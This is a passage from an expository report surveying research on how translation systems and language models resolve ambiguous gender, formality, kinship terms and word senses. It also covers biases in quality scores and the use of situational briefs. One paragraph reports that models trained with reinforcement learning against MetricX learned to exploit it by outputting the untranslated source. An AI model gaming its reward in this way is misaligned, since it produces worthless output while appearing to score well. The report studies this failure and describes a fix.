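GPT-4 was the most accurate of the 22 systems tested, averaging 71%. DeepL scored 66% and Google Translate 57%, while the weakest system, a small multilingual translator, scored 20%. On average, systems chose the word's most common meaning in 51% of their errors, and a meaning more common than the correct one in 76%. Accuracy was about 35 points lower for meanings ranked ninth or below in frequency than for the most common ones. Martelli and colleagues suggest that a system falls back on the frequencies in its training text when it is uncertain, much as systems do with masculine forms.

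The accuracy figures probably understate how good the translations were. The formula leaves out any translation that contains none of the listed words, which was true of a quarter of GPT-4's. Annotators had already reduced this problem by checking unclassified translations from some of the systems and adding words to the lists. That alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 71%, so many of the remaining unclassified translations may be right too. DiBiMT is also harder than ordinary text because, on average, it tests only about the fifth most common meaning of a word. GPT-4 produced its translations in November 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

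Every DiBiMT sentence contains a cue, so the test also can't show whether a system prefers "fleuve" or "rivière" when the text doesn't indicate where the river flows.

### Cues in neighbouring sentences

In February 2023, Castilho, Mallon and colleagues (2023), in *Do online Machine Translation Systems Care for Context?*, tested whether Google Translate, DeepL, Bing and ChatGPT used cues from outside the sentence. They wrote or adapted seven short English passages covering six problems, including word sense, gender and number. They placed the cue before the difficult sentence, after it or inside it, and requested translations into German, Irish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. (DeepL didn't offer Irish.)

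One passage was "That's a phone case. How do you know it is a case?" Google translated "case" into German correctly as "Hülle" (a cover) in the first sentence but as "Fall" (a legal case or an instance) in the second. When the researchers deleted the space between the sentences, Google used "Hülle" both times. They suspect that the system normally split its input into sentences and translated each separately, and that the missing space kept these two together.

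ChatGPT translated "case" correctly in German, Portuguese and Chinese regardless of where the cue appeared in the passage, but never in Irish. Another passage addressed the question "Can you believe that?" to a group of "future leaders". ChatGPT correctly chose between singular and plural "you" every time in German and Chinese, while none of the systems managed it in Irish. Overall, ChatGPT did better than the dedicated translators except in Irish. However, the study used only one or two passages for each problem, so it can't show how often any system fails.

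Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on 12 language models. In one example, the first sentence says that the speaker hasn't been to the river for a while, and the second is "It feels great to finally see it." In French, the final "it" must be "la" if the first sentence used "rivière" and "le" if it used "fleuve". The models received the French version of the first sentence and picked one of two translations of the second.

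GPT-4o picked correctly 88% to 92% of the time with simple prompts, and 97% of the time with a prompt to reason step by step. GPT-4 did worse with the reasoning prompt, scoring 88% compared with 90% to 95% without it. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, scored 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

Language models can therefore use the previous sentence well, at least when they only have to choose between two translations. But this test measures whether the pronoun agrees with a choice between "rivière" and "fleuve" that someone had already made for the model.

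### Subjects that Chinese leaves out

Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers often omit pronouns that the listener can work out. A Chinese speaker can answer "Did you see Bill today?" with just "kànjiàn le" ("saw"), which an English translator has to expand to something like "I saw him". *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (Li, Chen and He, 2026) cites a count of Chinese-English dialogue in which about 26% of the English pronouns had no counterpart in the Chinese.

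They gave seven language models Chinese passages containing 269 omitted pronouns, and two native speakers judged the English translations. A name or noun counted as correct in place of a pronoun if it referred to the right person or thing. The table gives the share of omitted pronouns that each model translated correctly with three kinds of input.

| Model | Plain text | Told that pronouns are missing | Positions marked in the text |
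|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35% | 34% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 37% | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 40% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38% | 40% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 47% | 65% |
| o4-mini | 38% | 50% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | 55% | 79% |

The best models could usually work out who an omitted word referred to once its position was marked, even though the mark didn't reveal the answer. Most of these ambiguities could therefore be resolved from cues in the text that the models had failed to use. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, also gained the most from a simple warning.

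When DeepSeek-R1 first translated a phone conversation about someone who misses his uncle, it wrote "I", as if the speaker were the one who was thinking of the uncle and had become talkative. It correctly wrote "he" when the positions of the missing pronouns were marked. Li and colleagues didn't count which pronouns the models favoured, so this one example doesn't show that "I" is a default.

Some omitted subjects refer to nobody in particular, as in a Chinese notice telling people to take off their shoes before entering a room. English can leave that subject out too ("Take off your shoes"). But when Li and colleagues asked the models whether each missing pronoun referred to someone or something specific, all except o4-mini nearly always answered yes.

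The study covers only Chinese, and both OpenAI models are small versions, so newer and larger models may do better.

### Who "we" includes

English "we" may or may not include the listener. "Shall we talk on the phone tomorrow?" includes the listener, but a shop's "we close at six" doesn't. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) notes that many languages mark this difference in their grammar. A wrong choice in translation can be awkward. For example, an Indonesian invitation that uses "kami" for "we" excludes the person being invited.

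*Who is we?* (2022) reports that 53.4% of the uses of "we" it counted in parliamentary debates excluded the listener, while 14.5% included them. A system that always chose the form that excludes the listener would therefore often be wrong. It is unclear which form translation systems choose, because published measurements are hard to find.

### Brothers, grandmothers and uncles

Kinship terms provide some of the clearest cases of a default overriding a cue. In December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues gave Google Translate the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me." It used the word for "elder brother" in Japanese, Korean, Hungarian and Mongolian, despite the word "younger" in the original. The Korean word, "hyeong", also implied that the speaker was male.

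Systems can also default to the younger relative. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) reports that Google Translate rendered "my sister is ten years older than me" in Javanese as a statement about a *younger* sibling. These examples are single sentences from older systems, so they show that such errors occurred but not how often.

Many languages also distinguish the two sides of the family. In Hindi, a father's elder brother is "tau" and his younger brother is "chacha", while both are "uncle" in English. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested whether five openly available language models could use such terms when the request specified the exact relationship. The models wrote birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean rather than translating them. The share of messages with an accepted term ranged from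 24% for Llama-3.3-70B to 72% for GLM-5.1.

In Hindi, the models scored an average of 43 percentage points higher on relatives on the father's side than on the matching relatives on the mother's side. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a gap of 90 points and used the word for a father's mother when the request was for a mother's mother. GLM-5.1 had a gap of only 3 points, and the average gap in Korean was 4, so this isn't a general preference for the father's side.

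Some messages failed because of their script, not because they named the wrong relative. The scoring program accepted only terms in the language's own script, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term 91% of the time when it saw four options, compared with 36% when it had to write the message itself. But the multiple-choice test was fairly easy because the wrong options weren't chosen to be close relatives.

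### Regional varieties and dates

A request for a translation "into Portuguese" doesn't specify a country. *P3B3* (2026), a set of 74 dialogues for testing which variety language models use, reports that models silently default to Brazilian Portuguese, even when the context suggests a reader in Portugal. It attributes this to the large amount of Brazilian text in training data. According to *Tradutor* (2025), Google Translate has added a separate model for European Portuguese alongside the original, which doesn't distinguish between varieties. Users can select the new model, but a request for just "Portuguese" still leaves the choice to the system.

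A date such as "03/04/2026" means 4 March if the writer is American and 3 April if the writer is British. The order is clear if the day is above 12, as in "03/14/2026", or if the text's origin is known. If a system copies the digits into a German translation, readers will expect the day first and take the date as 3 April, so the translation is wrong if the writer was American. None of the tests above includes dates, so it is unclear how often systems copy, reorder or spell them out.

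## What does a wrong choice cost, and do quality scores register it?

A wrong default can misrepresent a person, create work for whoever corrects the text, or spoil a conversation. Translation quality scores reflect these harms poorly. Many are also higher for masculine forms than for equally correct feminine ones, and developers use such scores to choose training data.

Suppose a system translates a woman's biography into Italian with masculine forms. Readers who don't know her will take her for a man. If she finds out, she has to correct the text or pay someone else to do it. A wrong level of politeness can offend the listener or make a kind remark sound cold.

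Researchers have mostly inferred the harm of a wrong choice from the translations themselves. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) found 105 papers on gender in machine translation, only 24 of which involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of those, the people took part as evaluators of the output rather than as users whom the errors might affect.

### The work of correcting feminine forms

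Savoldi and colleagues measured the extra work directly. They asked 88 people to *post-edit* (correct) Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish and German. Of these, 74 were professional translators and 14 were Italian high-school students.

Each set had 250 sentences. For every sentence, one participant made sure the translation described a woman and another made sure it described a man. They fixed other errors only where necessary. Each participant edited equal numbers of feminine and masculine versions, so a slow or fussy editor couldn't skew the comparison. The table gives the figure for women first, then men. "Gender open" means the English had no cue to the person's gender.

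| Sentences | Hours and minutes | Edits per 100 words | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, Wikipedia, gender stated | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, TED talks, gender open | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, Wikipedia, gender open | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
| The same, edited by students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |
| Spanish, Wikipedia, gender open | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
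| German, Wikipedia, gender open | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |

On average, the feminine versions took more than twice as long and needed about three times as many edits. Even when the English stated the gender, they took 36% longer. The students' results may best isolate the effect of gender, because the students changed little besides the gendered words, while the professionals also improved other parts of the text.

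The study counted the time for unchanged sentences as zero, although someone has to read those too. Most of the masculine sentences needed no change, so the true ratio between the working times is probably smaller. Every sentence also mentioned a person whose gender the translation had to express, as sentences in a CV or biography often do. Other kinds of text would need less extra work for the same length.

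Savoldi and colleagues then estimated what the professionals' Italian editing would cost at a base rate of €0.09 per word. Some agencies pay 35% of the base rate for up to 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for 10 to 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words and the masculine ones 4.6, so a text of 5,629 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. Other agencies pay a flat 35%, so both versions would cost €177.30 and the translator would do the extra work on the feminine one unpaid.

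The 14% difference in price depends on where the agency sets the boundary between price bands. With a tenth fewer edits, the feminine text would have fallen into the cheaper band and cost the same as the masculine one. The translators spent 78% more time on the feminine versions, so they would bear much of the cost either way.

Automatic measures of bias hardly reflected this effort. For each sentence, the researchers compared the machine's output with a feminine and a masculine human translation and took the difference in BLEU, the word-overlap score. This difference correlated only weakly with the differences in edits (−0.19) and time (−0.18), where −1 would be a perfect match. COMET, a newer score, did even worse. BLEU is erratic on single sentences, so a total over a whole test might still rank systems correctly, but a user can't use it to estimate how much work to expect.

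### Who can notice the error?

Post-editors can read both languages, and Savoldi and colleagues told them which gender was right. Most users have neither advantage. A woman who knows no German can't tell that "Ich bin Arzt" describes her as a man. The recipient can read the sentence but has no reason to doubt it, because the German is fluent. Even someone who compared both texts would have to know that the doctor is a woman to notice the error. A recipient would notice a misplaced "du", but might blame the sender rather than the software.

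Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people use translations they can't check in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*. In a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. They read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, and after each one chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. Two of the translations contained an error. In one, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The mistranslation pointed to a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

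Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed the errors and chose correctly. Those with some Spanish or none often followed a misleading translation to the wrong picture, and nobody's confidence fell noticeably when the translation was wrong. Visitors with no Spanish didn't give a lower rating to "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", although it is odd English. This group had only 63 visitors, so the study could have missed a small effect. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users rely on translations because they can't assess them, not because they are sure of them. A silent default is even harder to notice because it doesn't produce odd English.

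The sender's side of the problem is the subject of Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?* They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to send to a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong |
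|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 65% | 10.0% |
| A language model's comments on the translation | 69% | 13.3% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 72% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered from both texts | 77% | 7.8% |

Every type of feedback improved people's decisions except highlighting. Even with the best method, people got nearly a quarter of their decisions wrong, compared with the half expected from guessing. They were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

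The two best methods would also miss most of the errors this report is about, because both translate the Spanish back into English. "Soy médico" ("I am a doctor", said by a man) and the feminine "soy médica" both come back as "I am a doctor", and the familiar and polite forms of address both come back as "you". The English therefore looks right even when the Spanish has the wrong gender or formality.

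### Translated conversations

In conversation, a translation can be accurate and still fail. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) tested ten systems on 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles, translating between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scene, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of 16 yes-or-no criteria. These covered whether the translation kept the meaning, whether it kept the tone and purpose, and whether it suited the relationship between the speakers, for example by using the right honorifics. The same model then judged the translations, and the score was the share of criteria met.

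All ten systems did best on meaning, worse on tone and purpose, and worst on social fit. In one Indonesian scene, a character tells Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean version kept the meaning and scored in the top quarter of translations on CometKiwi, an automatic quality score. But it met only 2 of its 23 criteria, mainly because it sounded cold where the scene called for warmth.

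Quality scores and criteria disagreed fairly often, even for the strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among its translations that a given quality score placed in the top quarter, 10% to 12% met no more than 60% of their criteria. Among those in the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% met at least 90%. The quality scores did identify very bad translations, but they matched the criteria less closely for better systems.

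Language models also played the recipients, so these results don't show that any real listener took offence. Gemini wrote the criteria, judged the results and was one of the systems tested, so the scores could favour its own translations. Google Translate was also at a disadvantage because it received only the sentence, while the criteria took account of who was speaking to whom. Some of its failures were therefore guesses about missing context, though a listener would find the result just as cold.

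### What quality scores reward

BLEU counts how many of the translation's single words also appear in a human translation, called the *reference*. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, then

BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where the penalty lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference.

If the human translator rendered "The doctor is very tired today" as "Die Ärztin ist heute sehr müde", a system that writes the same sentence scores 100. A system that writes "Der Arzt ist heute sehr müde" scores 51, because it matches 4 of 6 words, 3 of 5 word pairs, 2 of 4 three-word sequences and 1 of 3 four-word sequences. The English supports both versions equally, and if the translator had chosen "der Arzt", the scores would be reversed.

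Scoring against a single reference makes one translator's arbitrary choice the correct answer. Since translators use the masculine more often for people of unknown gender, a system with a masculine default will tend to match them. Neutral wording loses points against either a masculine or a feminine reference. The same happens with politeness. In the subtitle test by Sennrich and colleagues, BLEU rose only when the politeness tag matched the human translation. A second reference containing the other form would remove the penalty, but most test sets have only one.

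Developers have since moved to learned scores, which respond to meaning as well as wording. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) explains that COMET, a widely used learned score, compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text in any language. Developers train it on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation. Ordinary COMET still uses a reference. A *quality estimator*, such as CometKiwi or MetricX, uses only the source and the translation, so the reference's arbitrary choices can't affect its score, but it may have learned to favor some choices over others.

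### Estimators that prefer the masculine

Zaranis and colleagues, whose work on filtering came up earlier, tested 11 quality estimators on pairs of human translations that differed only in gendered words. For English sentences with no cue, they calculated

score of the feminine version ÷ score of the masculine version,

which should equal 1. Nearly all of the estimators scored the masculine version significantly higher in nearly all of the eight target languages. Larger versions of CometKiwi had a stronger preference than smaller ones. Most estimators also rated neutral wording below gendered wording, although neutral wording is the only kind that adds nothing to the source.

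The researchers also tested sentences with a cue that makes only one gender correct. An estimator made an error if it didn't score the correct version higher. The ratios in the table are the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men.

| Estimator | Errors, cue in the sentence | Ratio, women to men | Errors, cue in an earlier sentence | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.7 | 19% | 6.7 |
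| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.9 | 14% | 4.9 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.8 | 24% | 7.0 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.2 | 28% | 1.6 |

Part of the imbalance in the last column may come from the test itself. Estimators normally handle one sentence at a time, so the researchers added the earlier sentence along with a machine translation of it. If that translation already referred to the person as a man, the estimator may have scored the masculine version higher because it matched.

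An estimator can also look fair because gender doesn't affect its scores. The language model Mistral 7B was among the least biased on sentences without a gender cue. On sentences with a cue in the preceding text, it gave the right and wrong versions the same score 85% of the time.

Newer estimators still score masculine versions higher than feminine ones. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that feminine versions in French scored 3% lower with MetricX 24 XL and 3.4% lower with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In German, the gaps were 0.1% and 2.5%.

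One objection is that the feminine version may be the worse translation. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) makes this criticism of GAMBIT+, another test of bias in quality estimators. The Icelandic part of GAMBIT+ contains invented feminine words, and even a pair of identical job titles with "(fem.)" added to one. In Icelandic, a masculine job title is also correct for a woman, so an estimator should give the invented words lower scores. The objection is weaker against Zaranis and colleagues, who used professional translations and found that masculine versions also scored higher in several languages where the feminine forms are ordinary words.

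Jang and colleagues also propose a correction. Language models look for gender cues and write versions of the translation with other genders, and the estimator scores them all. For a sentence without a cue, the bias B is five times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The final score is

w × (a language model's score) + (1 − w) × (the estimator's score), where w = B ÷ (1 + B).

If the versions score 0.82 and 0.80, B is 0.1 and w is about 0.09, so the language model gets only about 9% of the weight. The improvements were correspondingly modest. With CometKiwi 22, the gap in French shrank from 2.2% to 1.4%. For Hindi sentences with a cue, the right version scored higher in 74% of pairs, up from 55%. Neutral wording still scored below gendered wording in all three languages tested.

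### How a score's preference gets into the next model

Even a gap of 2% or 3% can matter, because developers often use scores to decide which translations to keep. Many translations score close to the cut-off, so a small difference can decide whether they are kept. This is why the filter described earlier discarded more feminine translations than masculine ones.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how quality scores are used to train a current family of translation models. For each chosen source text, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 128 translations, and MetricX selected the best for training. If the 128 differed only in gender, scoring masculine forms even slightly but consistently higher would make every selected translation masculine, but they also differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect. In the earlier test by Zaranis and colleagues,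 choosing among 50 samples hardly changed the lean toward masculine forms.

TranslateGemma then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model's translations are scored and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. One of the scores came from MetricX. Another measured overlap with reference translations, which MetricX had helped select.

Reinforcement learning can magnify small differences. A common method, which Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used, has the model write eight translations of each sentence and gives each one an *advantage*:

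advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose the eight translations differ only in gender, with four masculine versions scoring 0.82 and four feminine ones scoring 0.80. The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the masculine versions get an advantage of +1 and the feminine ones −1. A gap ten times as large would produce the same advantages. Other differences between translations add noise, but this tends to cancel out over many sentences, leaving the effect of any consistent preference for one gender.

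Liu and colleagues saw this kind of amplification with cruder faults. MetricX can give high scores to text in the wrong language, including an untranslated copy of the source. Models trained on these scores learned to exploit this, and in some languages they repeated the source sentence. The researchers fixed the problem by checking that the output was in the right language and that its words corresponded to those in the source. Neither check would catch a gender default, because "Arzt" and "Ärztin" are both German and both correspond to "doctor".

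None of these studies followed a gender preference all the way from an estimator into a newly trained model. The individual steps are well documented, but it is unknown how much they add to a model's existing default. MetricX was among the estimators closest to treating the genders equally, so TranslateGemma may be a mild case.

Human evaluation can catch some problems that automatic scores miss. Professional translators marked errors in the output of TranslateGemma's largest model and preferred it to the original Gemma 3 in seven of ten language pairs. They found no improvement from English into German, although the MetricX score had improved by about a quarter on a different test set. But counting errors can't reveal that a system defaults to one gender either, because neither gender is an error when the source leaves it open.

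## Does describing the situation lead to better choices?

A short description of who is speaking to whom, and why, usually leads large language models to choose more suitable wording, especially in informal text. This works only if the model can follow the description and the user knows what to put in it. Most dedicated translation systems can't use such descriptions, so researchers first supplied the missing facts in simpler ways.

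### Tags and added phrases

Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea of the politeness tag to gender. They took speeches from the European Parliament, looked up each speaker's gender, and put a tag such as "FEMALE" in front of every English sentence. They trained two systems for each of ten target languages, one with the tags and one without.

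In French, the tags raised BLEU, the word-overlap score, by 1.4 points. For a woman who said she was happy, the tagged system wrote "je suis heureuse", while the untagged one wrote "je suis heureux". But the tagged system still described an embarrassed woman with a masculine word. In the other nine languages, the score changed by less than half a point, and in five of them it fell. Four of those five don't change adjectives or verbs to match the speaker's gender, so the tag was of little use there.

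The French gain came from more than gender endings. The score rose by 1.1 points for men's speeches and 1.2 for women's, although men made two thirds of the speeches and so had less to gain. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that the tagged system also chose different words, such as "plusieurs remarques" ("several remarks") in place of "un nombre de commentaires" ("a number of comments"). They think it had learned that men and women tend to word things differently. A user who only wants feminine endings might therefore also get a different style.

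A single tag for a whole sentence can also affect the wrong person. In "the doctor thanked the mechanic", a feminine tag meant for the doctor might lead the system to translate the mechanic as a woman too. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, found this kind of error and proposed tagging individual words instead.

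The method that Moryossef and colleagues used on the comedy monologue needed no retraining. They added "She said to them:" before each sentence, then deleted the phrase from the Hebrew translation. They reasoned that translation systems learn to match pronouns with the people they refer to, so "she" should make the "I" that follows feminine. The phrase was easy to remove because it nearly always stayed separate from the rest of the Hebrew sentence.

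The phrase raised BLEU by 2.3 points, but gender may account for only about half of that. "I said:", which doesn't indicate gender, still added 1.2 points, while "She said:" added 2.1. Moryossef and colleagues suspect that the word "said" pushed the system towards spoken language. They also tested Google Translate with "He said:" and "She said:" on one example in each of ten languages. It produced the right forms in six, but used the masculine both times in Portuguese, Russian and Catalan, and the feminine both times in Czech.

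### What a human translator expects to know

A tag supplies one fact, whereas professional translators request, or even require, a brief that explains what the translation is for, where it will appear and who will read it (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*). A university might explain that a text will go on its website for prospective foreign students and their parents. The translator can then work out how formal "you" should be, even if the university never mentions pronouns.

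The theory behind this practice dates to 1978, when the linguist Hans Vermeer proposed that a translation's purpose, or *skopos*, should determine how the translator writes it. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, the translation scholar Nord adds that translators must check whether the purpose can work in the target culture. For example, being polite to a stranger in a German online forum usually doesn't require "Sie".

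Taken to an extreme, the theory would let a client's wishes override the author's text. Nord (2007) proposes loyalty as a corrective in *Function plus Loyalty*. Carpuat and colleagues describe a lasting disagreement in translation ethics between scholars who put the client's instructions first and those who prioritize the precise meaning of the original. Underspecified choices mostly avoid this conflict. The English "doctor" can be translated as either "Arzt" or "Ärztin" in German, so a brief that selects one doesn't contradict the author.

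### Testing briefs on language models

Merx and colleagues ran a much larger test of briefs than earlier ones, which had each covered one language pair and a handful of passages. They had four of Google's Gemma models translate 504 English sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. The sentences came from conversations, social media, stories, how-to guides and other kinds of text. Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model, used notes supplied with the collection to draft a brief of one to three sentences for each English sentence, and a person revised it.

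One brief described "I am glad that you agree" as a casual, sarcastic message between female friends. Without the brief, a model wrote "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", which uses the polite "you" and gives both the masculine and feminine forms of the adjective. With the brief, it wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", which uses the familiar "you" and has no gendered words.

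Each model translated every sentence in four conditions: alone, with its brief, with five similar sentences and their translations as examples, and within its full English paragraph, with the sentence marked. Gemini 3 Flash gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100. The *translation rating* measured how well the translation kept the meaning, and *adaptedness* measured how well it suited the brief. Gemini was always given the brief but not told whether the translating model had received it. The table shows average adaptedness over the five languages. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

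| Model | Sentence alone | Similar examples | Full paragraph | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 63.9 | 66.1 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 74.2 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 82.6 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 97.4 |

For the three larger models, the brief helped far more than examples or the paragraph. Part of this advantage is built into the score, since a model without the brief has to guess the situation. A translation that doesn't fit the brief may still suit another situation, as "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord" would suit an email to a colleague. The gain therefore shows how much the missing information matters and that the models can use it, but not that the translations made without a brief were bad.

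To check the judge, one native speaker of each language scored 160 translations. The speakers' ratings for meaning matched the judge's fairly closely, with correlations from 0.73 in Khmer to 0.87 in French and Indonesian. Agreement on adaptedness was weaker, from 0.54 in Khmer to 0.82 in French, so the French results are more trustworthy than the Khmer ones. The speakers also confirmed that the same translation can get very different scores for meaning and adaptedness. The Khmer speaker gave one translation 100 for meaning but 50 for adaptedness because its tone was too harsh.

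Briefs helped most with informal text. For Gemma-3 27B, adaptedness rose by 16.5 points in conversations and 14.8 in social media comments, but only 2.5 in how-to guides. A second test on more than 50 languages showed a similar pattern. In French, social media gained 21 points, while news lost one. Language models probably tend to produce the written style that dominates their training text, and that style already suits news and instructions.

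A brief can describe the situation ("a conversation between two female friends") or state the tone to use ("casual language"). Merx and colleagues tested these parts separately on Gemma-3 27B. In French, the situation alone produced 69% of the full brief's gain and the tone alone 67%. In Javanese, which has an elaborate system of speech levels, the situation produced only 42% and the tone 79%. The model could apparently choose the right tone for a chat between friends in French, but in Javanese the brief often had to state it. Describing the situation therefore works least well in languages where a model is weaker. These may also be the languages whose speech levels foreign users find hardest to name.

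### When more information does harm

The smallest model, Gemma-3 4B, failed more often when it received a brief. The share of its Javanese outputs that were in the wrong language or weren't translations at all rose from 7% to 45.5%. It often wrote Indonesian instead of Javanese, or answered a question that it should have translated. In Ukrainian, the failure rate rose from 2.6% to 16.5%. The 12B and 27B models failed less than 0.6% of the time with or without a brief.

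The small model could use a brief when it managed to translate, since adaptedness rose by 14.7 points among its successful Javanese translations. Merx and colleagues then trained it on translations that the 27B model had made with briefs, which cut the failure rate to 4% in Javanese and to zero in Ukrainian. Training on Ukrainian alone also cut the Javanese failure rate to 7.6%, so the model had mostly learned how to handle a brief rather than learning more Javanese.

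The full paragraph lowered Gemma-3 27B's adaptedness by 2.3 points, even though it often shows who is talking and in what tone. Merx and colleagues next had the model read the same paragraph, write its own brief on the setting, audience and tone, and translate the sentence with that brief. Adaptedness rose by 6.5 points, which was 71% of the gain from briefs that a person had revised. For Gemma-4 31B, the share was 80%.

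The model had the same information both times, so the difference must come from how it used that information. Merx and colleagues found that in the reasoning Gemma-4 31B writes before it answers, it tended to draft a translation immediately and then go over individual words, rarely addressing who the audience was. Writing a brief first makes the model specify the audience before it starts translating.

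This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers read the reasoning of Gemma-4 31B, which the paragraph had slightly helped (by 0.9 points), but not that of the Gemma-3 models, which it had harmed. The format of the request also caused part of the harm. When Gemma-3 27B translated all the sentences of a paragraph as a numbered list instead of translating one marked sentence, the loss of 2.3 points became a gain of 0.3.

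GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the study, gained 10.4 points from a brief and 2.9 from the paragraph, so the brief kept its advantage even with a model that may read context better than the others. Some of that advantage comes from notes that the collection's compilers added about each text, which contain facts missing from the paragraph. A model that writes its own brief doesn't have these notes, so if the paragraph doesn't indicate whether two people are friends, the model can only leave the question open or guess. If it guesses, it is still silently choosing a default.

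### Gender in the sentence before

Adaptedness mainly reflects tone. To test gender, Merx and colleagues used the part of MT-GenEval in which only an earlier sentence reveals whether someone is a man or a woman. Gemma-3 27B translated these examples into eight languages, and a program scored the translations without a judge model. MT-GenEval's own score gives full marks to an empty translation, so the researchers also required at least one word with the right gender.

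| What the model received | Right gender |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 47.0% |
| The sentence in its paragraph | 67.5% |
| The sentence with a brief stating the gender | 72.9% |
| The sentence with a brief the model wrote itself | 60.7% |

Adding the paragraph raised accuracy by about 20 points, to 67.5%, so the model often found and used the cue. The brief raised it further, to 72.9%, but the researchers had taken the gender from the test's answer key. The 72.9% therefore measures how well the model follows a stated fact when it doesn't have to find that fact itself.

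All these figures are probably too low, because the program also counts some harmless words as errors. For example, it treats the "le" in the French date "le 17 mars" as a masculine form if the correct translation has "du 17 mars". This affects every condition, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages.

The self-written brief did worse here than the plain paragraph, although it did better for tone. A brief about setting, audience and tone needn't mention that the librarian is a man, so the model probably lost that fact when it replaced the paragraph with the brief. A developer could supply both, but the study didn't test that combination.

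Stating the person's gender in a brief helped even when the sentence already indicated it, raising accuracy from 59.2% to 65.2% on another part of MT-GenEval.

### When the judge can't see the brief

Briefs also seemed to help the three larger models preserve meaning, raising their average translation ratings by 2.0 to 3.6 points. That result depends on what the judge is shown. Merx and colleagues rescored Gemma-3 27B's French and Khmer translations, hiding the brief from the judge when it rated meaning and the English text when it rated adaptedness.

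| Change when the model had a brief | French | Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, judge sees the brief | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| Meaning, judge doesn't see the brief | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Adaptedness, judge sees the English | +9.3 | +7.9 |
| Adaptedness, judge doesn't see the English | +12.7 | +7.2 |

The gain in adaptedness remained, but the gain in meaning became a loss. The judge may have marked justified changes as errors because it wasn't shown the reason for them. Or the model may have translated too freely. The sarcastic French translation includes "finalement" ("in the end"), which isn't in the English "I am glad that you agree". Readers may welcome the addition if they know the message is sarcastic, but otherwise they may consider it a mistake. The native speakers had always seen the brief, so their scores don't show which explanation is right.

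The experiment therefore supports the claim that briefs make translations suit their situation, but not that they make them more accurate. This matters to someone who only needs the right word for "you", because a brief about tone can change the whole sentence, while a narrow request for "tu" leaves less room for other changes.

The judge, the drafter of the briefs and the Gemma models also come from Google, which could bias the judge towards some outputs. A partial check with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models found a similar average gain in adaptedness, 9.7 points, but used the same judge.

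### How training for translation can weaken control

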